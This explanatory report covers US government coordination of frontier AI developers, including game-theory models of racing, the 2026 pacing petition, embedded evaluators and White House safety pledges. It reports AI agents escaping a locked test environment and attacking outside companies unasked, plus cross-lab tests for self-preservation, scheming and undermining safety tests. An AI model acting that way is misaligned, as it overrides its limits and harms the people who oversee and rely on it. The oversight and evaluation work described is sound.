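# The US government's role in coordinating AI developers, and how it relates to voluntary industry efforts

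## What does coordination among AI developers mean, and what can a government add?

Coordination among AI developers means that competing companies share information, follow common rules or limit their conduct together. The companies at issue are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (also known as SpaceXAI), which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each can take many precautions alone, such as testing a model before release, guarding it against theft or deciding not to sell it. Other precautions lose much of their value if one competitor does not take them, and a company that takes them may lose business to a rival that does not.

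The question became urgent in the United States in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. As Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. Supporters use the term "pacing" for slowing the growth of AI capability, without necessarily stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly made the same case, and the heads of several rival companies agreed within hours. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("the Accord"), a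 one-page voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits.

### Why companies race when all would prefer caution

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to race or to hold back, which means spending extra months on safety work before training the next model. The invented numbers below represent how much each outcome is worth to each company, counting both profit and the risk of a disaster.

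| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both companies prefer joint caution, worth 3 to each, to a joint race, worth 2. But A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each instead of 3. Economists call the general pattern a collective action problem and this two-player version a prisoner's dilemma. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a 2019 passage in which Amanda Askell and colleagues applied the idea to AI safety, saying that all developers would gain if all cooperated, yet each believes that its own interest lies in defecting.

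A promise does not change the payoffs in the table, so A still gains one point by racing whether or not it believes B's pledge to hold back. A penalty of 2 points for any company that races would change them. Against a cautious rival, racing would then yield 2 points and holding back 3. Against a racing rival, racing would yield 0 and holding back 1. Caution would therefore be the better choice whatever the rival does.

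Researchers have built more detailed versions of this game. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between a safe and an unsafe action over many rounds. The safe action brings one unit of progress at a cost, while the unsafe one brings 1.5 units but raises the company's own risk of a setback. The race ends at a time neither company knows in advance, and whichever is ahead wins a prize. Each company's unsafe actions endanger only itself in this game, but the disasters that most worry the petition's signatories would affect everyone. The economist Gan (2026) models that case in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each of three companies keeps the full commercial benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. In Gan's main scenario, companies that race pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months,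 compared with 69 months under a common rule. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down, but not to that pace.

Those figures illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements. Gan takes the 18 months, and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of commercial rivalry so that racing companies devote half their computing power to research. The finding that rivalry drives most of the race therefore depends partly on how Gan fits the model.

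The prisoner's dilemma may also be the wrong game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. The danger grows as the leading company moves further ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither company gains by abandoning alone). When it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium, and in between, either can be one. The table can imitate the middle case if the reward for racing alone is lowered from 4 to 2.5, to reflect the risk that a lone racer is ruined by a disaster it causes. Each company then does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back.

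Much of the argument about government's role depends on which of these cases resembles the real industry, and nobody has measured that. In the low-danger case, companies need someone to change their incentives, while in the middle case they need confidence in one another, which is easier to provide. Fudenberg and Koh add that if a company can hide its newest capabilities for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting and pacing harder to sustain. The companies in their model care about a disaster only as a loss of profit. Companies that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find restraint easier.

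### Five things that developers might coordinate

The least restrictive form of coordination is sharing information about threats, such as a warning that a criminal group has found a way around a model's safeguards. At a workshop in May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department, described information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives the purpose of this sharing as collective learning and prevention. A company gives up little by passing on a warning, and each recipient decides for itself what to do.

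Testing each other's models requires more of companies, because the tester needs access that exposes weaknesses and trade secrets to a competitor. Companies can reduce this problem by having the same outsider test their models. Amodei's proposal relies on embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff.

Companies might agree on common safety standards for the models themselves, such as which tests a model must pass before release or which dangerous abilities call for extra safeguards. But a company that helps set such a standard gains influence over when a competitor's model may reach the market, and could use that influence against the competitor. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral stresses this danger.

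To give notice of an incident, a company must report its own failure, possibly to people who can punish it. NIST's workshop material distinguishes this from information sharing, describing an incident report as a formal notification to a designated authority after a particular event. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It lists ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, and one of them is to notify the government.

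Limits on the pace of development are the most restrictive form of coordination, because speed is a large part of how these companies compete. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, defines such agreements as coordinated commitments to slow capability development until safety research catches up. A limit might cap the share of computing power that each company spends on making models more capable, or require a pause until a model passes some test. The petitioners concede that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

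The order is rough in the middle, where a strict testing standard may bind a company more tightly than a loose reporting rule. But the two ends differ in kind, because slowing down alone leaves a company worse off in the payoff table, while sharing a warning hardly resembles the situation the table describes.

### Policies, agreements, promises and duties

The same precaution can have four different bases. One is a company's own policy, as when OpenAI paused its model training after the July break-in. No competitor had to consent, and OpenAI could reverse the pause at will.

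When AI companies agree to restrain themselves, each one's restraint depends on the others'. This eases the fear of being the only one to slow down, but antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow development. The plaintiffs accept that any of the companies may slow its own work for safety, as The Korea Times reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), but they object to rivals agreeing to do so. They do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). These are the plaintiffs' allegations and their view of the law.

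In a promise to government, each company makes a commitment to public officials. The Accord is a promise of this type, and it is voluntary because no statute or regulation requires it. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and has no terms on how fast companies develop AI, so it leaves the reward for racing in the payoff table unchanged.

A legal duty binds a company whether or not it agrees. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. Legal duties vary in how long they last. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a 2023 presidential order required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government, but that oversight disappeared after a change of administration.

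These distinctions are less clear in practice. Fortune also wrote that officials' findings about GPT-5.6 "forced" OpenAI to delay its full release. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request much like an order.

### The federal actors

Six parts of the federal government matter most here.

- The White House negotiates pledges with companies and directs federal agencies through executive orders.
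- Congress alone can pass a statute, which is the way to create a lasting duty for developers, give an agency new powers or exempt conduct from antitrust law.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
- The Justice Department enforces federal antitrust law, in criminal cases as well as civil ones.
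- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares civil antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department and also polices unfair and deceptive business practices.
- The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the country's intelligence agencies and since October 2026 has led the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI.

According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the task force's name reflects a recent executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is therefore now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though its older name is still more familiar.

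The Force connects several of these actors. Its members include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. That task force coordinates the department's AI cases, deals with the Force on the department's behalf and advises on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to a law firm's briefing, Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its stated purposes do not include slowing AI down. President Trump gave the Force the task of keeping America in the lead.

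### What a government can add

A government can convene the parties. Rivals who distrust one another, or who fear that a private meeting will look like a conspiracy, may come when an official invites them. They can then commit at the same time, so nobody has to move first. Convening helps most in Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, where companies would hold back if they expected the others to. It doesn't change the payoffs, so it does little to restrain companies that would race regardless of what the others did.

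Compliance checks by a government can address the problem of hidden capabilities. A company will hesitate to trust a competitor's account of its unreleased models, or to open its own laboratory to that competitor. A public body can inspect both companies and tell each what it needs to know. CAISI can do part of this. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards. Those evaluations establish what a model can do, but to check whether a company is keeping to an agreed speed, an inspector would need to see how the company uses its computing power.

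Only public authorities can protect cooperation from legal challenge. Antitrust enforcers can publish guidance on how they intend to act, and Congress can pass an antitrust exemption, a statute that removes specified conduct from antitrust law. Holland & Knight judges that existing statutes give pacing agreements only partial protection. Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between companies or at least enabled them.

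The government can also compel companies to coordinate, which corresponds to the 2-point penalty in the payoff table. Compulsion applies even to companies that would never join a voluntary scheme. It also carries the largest risk of error, because a badly written rule binds every company at once. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of intervention warn it could mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

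### Following, working alongside or replacing

These roles can follow, complement, or replace what companies arrange among themselves. Government follows when companies work out a practice and an agency later endorses it or Congress writes it into law. It complements a private arrangement when each side supplies something the other lacks. It replaces one when officials set the rule themselves and a private agreement on the same subject is no longer needed.

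Mandatory insurance is an example of the middle relation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that free-riding keeps developers from policing themselves, because each would benefit if the industry avoided disasters but would rather others bore the expense. A law could require every developer to carry catastrophe insurance and encourage the companies to insure one another. The companies would then have reason to use their technical knowledge to write and update safety rules for the whole group. The law would also keep any company from opting out and shield their cooperation on safety from antitrust claims.

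One way to tell the three relations apart is to ask what would happen if the government withdrew. A practice that officials merely endorsed would probably continue. The insurance scheme would lose its reluctant members and its legal protection, but the companies could continue parts of it. A rule that existed only as a government command would end, as the 2023 reporting duty did.

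## What can the companies coordinate on their own, and where do they say they need the government?

Frontier developers already coordinate without a federal mandate, mostly by sharing information with each other, such as warnings, test results and findings about software flaws. None of these arrangements limits how fast a company may train its next model.

### Warnings, cross-tests and a shared model

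The companies' main standing body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses that could let someone defeat a model's safeguards, attempts by outsiders to break into or manipulate a model, and new abilities that could cause large-scale harm. xAI was not a member when the companies signed.

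The Forum has no legal power over its members. A company that stopped contributing might lose the others' goodwill and eventually their warnings, but it could go on selling its models. That risk may be enough to keep members sharing ordinary warnings, which take little effort to pass on and which every member wants to receive. It is harder to get a company to report a dangerous new ability in an unreleased model, because the report also shows competitors how far the company has got. Members exchange this information in private, so outsiders cannot judge how much each one discloses.

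In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested whether four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, were willing to help with misuse, and could undermine safety tests. OpenAI tested how well Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, how well they resisted attempts to talk them out of their safeguards, how often they invented facts, and whether they schemed. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could run its tests.

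Each company published unflattering findings about the other's models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in its tests for invented facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more errors.

The exercise left out most of what matters for pacing. All the models were already public, so no result could delay a release. Neither company inspected the other's training process, unreleased systems or internal use of AI, and neither had promised to repeat the exercise. Such testing also depends on the competitor's continued permission. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. Wojciech Zaremba,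 an OpenAI co-founder, told TechCrunch that the two matters were unrelated.

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, depends on a single company's model. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too capable at finding exploitable software flaws for general release, so it gave the model to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in important software and share what they learned. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. A partner that leaves loses access to the model, and the project would end if Anthropic left. Google takes part mainly as an owner of software that needs protecting. OpenAI was not a launch partner, and the arrangement does not stop a rival developer from selling an equally capable model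 to anyone.

### Safety policies and the pledge to pause alone

A company can publish a safety policy without exchanging anything with its rivals, though they can copy it and the public can hold the company to it. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other developers followed with their own. Under such a policy, the company tests each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If it finds them, it withholds the model until it has matching safeguards.

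The company that writes such a policy can also rewrite it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* described an early case in May 2025. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of risk, including detailed warning signs, before it reached the third. It then released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without publishing those warning signs. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company also said, correctly, that its current policy defined fourth-level thresholds, but that policy did not define the warning signs.

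State law has since made it harder to abandon these policies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework. But a company can write one document to comply with the law and still follow a different one. According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic wrote a separate framework for California's law and kept its own policy alongside it.

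In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the most demanding part of its policy, a commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Semafor reported that month that under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do leading safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

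Anthropic's argument follows the logic of the payoff table, but it isn't conclusive. In Gan's model, rivals slow down somewhat when one company does, so a lone pause achieves something, though much less than a common rule. OpenAI did pause alone after the July break-in, but its own agents had caused the damage, which gave it a reason to stop that its rivals did not share. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the conclusion it reached. The change removed one of the few public promises by a leading developer to stop regardless of what others did.

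A mutual pledge would meet Anthropic's objection, and researchers had already designed one. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause similar work too. All of them would resume only after they had studied the ability and put precautions in place. The paper sets out four versions of the scheme:

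- each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure;
- the developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions;
- one auditor tests every participant's models, and all pause if any model fails;
- the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause.

Companies could start the first without anyone's permission. The second and third are agreements between competitors, so they raise antitrust questions, which Alaga and Schuett name as an obstacle. Only a government can create the fourth.

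### The July letter

The employees' petition to Washington, a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", was published on 28 July 2026. The signatories say that AI could make the future far better but that nothing guarantees this. They add that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict exactly how much this would speed up progress. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

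The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, and the software developer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. Fortune reported that several company leaders signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

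The signatories asked for the means to slow down, but not for a slowdown itself. Their request is addressed to the government rather than their employers, and it doesn't specify a speed, a condition that would trigger a limit, or an agency to enforce one. This probably helps explain why so many people signed, because researchers who think AI should slow down at once could sign alongside those who only want the option. For the same reason, the letter is weak evidence that the signatories would agree on when to slow down.

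### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and argued that companies should slow down now, for two reasons. First, AI systems are doing more and more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), which he thinks could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in the July incident, a large group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over computers across the internet, but he gave no calculation for this.

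Pacing, as Amodei uses the term, also requires outsiders to confirm that each company has taken enough time to make its models safe. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too simple for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes even an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

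Developers could take Amodei's first step without the government. Each would admit embedded evaluators, who could check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers, but Amodei also asked governments to require it of Anthropic's competitors.

In the second step, which Amodei calls democratic coordination, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that laws take time, so companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime. He was more cautious about the limits, writing that some forms of coordination that would matter for pacing are "legally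 challenging" and will need government support.

Only governments can take the third step, in which the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. A company cannot negotiate for its country or demand to inspect a foreign laboratory. Amodei listed the steps in order of difficulty but said they need not happen strictly in that order.

Putting evaluators inside each company first makes sense because rivals have little reason to rely on a promise to slow down that they cannot check. The evaluators could then verify a later agreement on speed. Amodei calls this first step the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. But verification, like convening, does little by itself to restrain a company that benefits from racing regardless.

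### How the rivals answered

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. He called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He also said pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions we’ve had at OpenAI in recent weeks". That remark describes talks within OpenAI and does not show that the company was negotiating with competitors, although Axios reported that Altman had said in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development.

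Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied, "Dario is right." He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This is a much narrower idea than Amodei's. Withholding a model protects the public from its misuse, but the company can still use it internally to build the next one, which is the first of Amodei's two concerns. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support and that President Trump rejected a slowdown.

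Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither Altman's statement nor Musk's fully endorsed the plan. Of Amodei's rivals, only Altman attached a specific commitment to his support. The public show of agreement still prompted four subscribers to file an antitrust suit six days later.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that one company's promise can spread to others without any agreement, through a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes exert the same pressure. This would change the payoff table, because a company that holds back would gain staff and reputation that partly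 make up for lost speed.

The evidence for it is Amodei's account of his recruiting. Mowshowitz cautions that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of how much recruits care about safety. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, but that a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field.

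### How embedded evaluators work

OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic offers a small test of this theory, because both companies had published terms by the end of November.

Outside testers previously worked from what a company chose to send them. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, did early work with Anthropic and OpenAI that *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes as informal pilots. By 2026, when METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it had a version of the report that included five passages withheld from the public, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could ask the company questions but could not search its internal records directly.

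Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators would instead see that material and tell the public their conclusions. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Only evaluators in the top tier, where METR is, get employee-like access.

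OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with its own task. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Goodfire will study how models work internally, chiefly to help OpenAI's researchers. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

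METR's terms at Anthropic differ in several ways from Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* gives the fullest account of METR's terms. The details of Apollo's come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, and from Apollo's own statements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
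|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Code, data, training results and models relevant to four agreed claims |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold items for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because they are unfavourable |
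| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Only employees whom OpenAI authorises, though Apollo may suggest names |
| Publishing | No company veto; Anthropic may redact narrow categories set in advance, and METR may object in public | Independent conclusions; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain how that affects its findings |

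Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may report the refusal.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of what Altman had promised. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. The terms support his reading, because the assessors have a list of approved staff they can talk to, which employees do not usually need, and their access is limited to selected models for four months rather than continuing. OpenAI describes this as a first phase, so the terms may widen.

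Apollo's team can test whether certain models behave as OpenAI claims. That is not enough to verify pacing, because a team limited to agreed models and periods could not tell whether the company was training something faster elsewhere. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to what that check would require, but model architecture is off limits, partly because the evaluators may also work for competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share details of the architecture when the stakes justify it.

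### Whether the evaluators are independent, and what they can do

The most common objection is that the companies choose their own reviewers and write the terms. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had become more open. Disputes are likely to recur, because judging a risk often requires the information that a company most wants to keep secret.

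Anthropic responds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems able to meet the financial condition, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But a company has more influence over an evaluator through access than through money, because it may not renew the arrangement if the evaluator offends it, and no other source can supply the same information.

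Another of Anthropic's partners, the consulting firm Accenture, fits the conditions less well. In September, Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

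Critics also doubt that the teams are large enough. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell answered that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

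A more important difference between METR and a bank examiner is that the examiner works for an authority that can fine the bank or order it to change its conduct. METR can publish a critical report, but it cannot delay a model or impose a penalty. Anthropic itself concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

An outside evaluator's report can still prompt others to act. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR told Reuters that its report will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work. Readers will then know how far to rely on it. If the findings are bad, customers and employees can leave, and officials can act. California's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it put growth and speed ahead of safety. A company that had slowed down on condition that its competitors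 did too would learn if one of them had not. But these responses all depend on someone having both a reason and the power to act, and an adverse finding about a lucrative model might hurt a company less than a delay would.

By early December the programmes existed but were incomplete. Mowshowitz judged that neither company had entirely kept its promise of employee-like access, and he attributed this largely to the cost of protecting intellectual property, which affects even well-meaning developers. A company that gives full access takes a risk that its competitors can avoid by offering less, so this voluntary step is subject to the same competitive pressure as the others.

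Anthropic, which made the first pledge, does not regard voluntary action as sufficient. In its policy framework, it asks for a federal law requiring every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would also cover embedded evaluators and pacing. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

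## What have companies' pledges to the White House achieved?

Two presidents have persuaded AI companies to make public promises about safety. Joe Biden's White House obtained eight commitments in July 2023, and Donald Trump's obtained the Accord in September 2026. Researchers have had time to check how companies carried out the 2023 commitments. The Accord was two months old in early December 2026, and none of its deadlines had passed.

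### The eight commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the first commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The three-page text covered product safety, security and public trust. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

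The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company could release a model that equalled GPT-4 without breaking its pledge. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which made more sense for companies behind the leaders.

The White House did not set up a way to check whether companies kept their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on words from the original text. A company earned a point on a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 percent and settled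 the rest with their co-authors.

The average company earned 53 percent of the points. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had joined only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
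|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities and misuse, using their own staff and outside experts | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft and leaks | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Publish what models can do, their limits and their suitable uses | 64% |
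| Study risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy | 55% |
| Use AI to help solve society's greatest problems | 35% |

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, and both rank it last. The average is 17 percent if Palantir is among the eleven companies with no points, as in the paper's text, and 23 percent if Palantir gets full marks, as in one of its tables.

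Companies scored highest on their commitment to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, partly because many of the fourteen that received full marks made no models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The scores for sharing information matter most for coordination. All sixteen companies earned a point for joining a forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Nine showed that they shared information with other companies beyond what they published. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government non-public information, through agreements that let the Institute test their models. Joining a forum required little of a company, so it is not surprising that more companies did that than showed they had shared information.

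### What the scores can prove

A low score may mean only that a company did not disclose what it had done. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A company might protect its model weights well but not describe how, for fear of helping thieves. A zero for security is therefore weaker evidence of a broken promise than a zero for public reporting. Still, at least one company published enough to earn each security point, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more.

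Scores can also be too generous. The promise to protect children was so vague that Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the point by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. But the researchers gave Meta no point for its claim that it had shared information by publishing material about its models. They also gave Salesforce no credit for a scheme that rewards people for finding software flaws, because the company did not state that the scheme covered its AI systems.

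In an earlier check in 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information and reporting. The 35 percent for testing in the table is lower than her finding might suggest because the 2025 study also covered the nine companies that joined later. Those nine earned less than 20 percent of the testing points, while the original seven earned 57 percent.

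Neither study shows that the pledge changed what companies did. All sixteen companies published what their models could do, but doing so also helps advertise the models. The July signatories averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that joined in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's practices were already closer to the commitments. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. Membership may have helped, but companies that already did more safety work may also have been more willing to join.

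Wang and colleagues recommend that officials state exactly what counts as keeping a future pledge, tailor pledges to each company's business, and require companies to disclose enough for the public to check whether they kept their pledges.

### The text of the Accord

The Accord has fewer signatories than the 2023 commitments. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and all these companies except xAI had also made the earlier commitments. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had been among the first seven to make the 2023 commitments.

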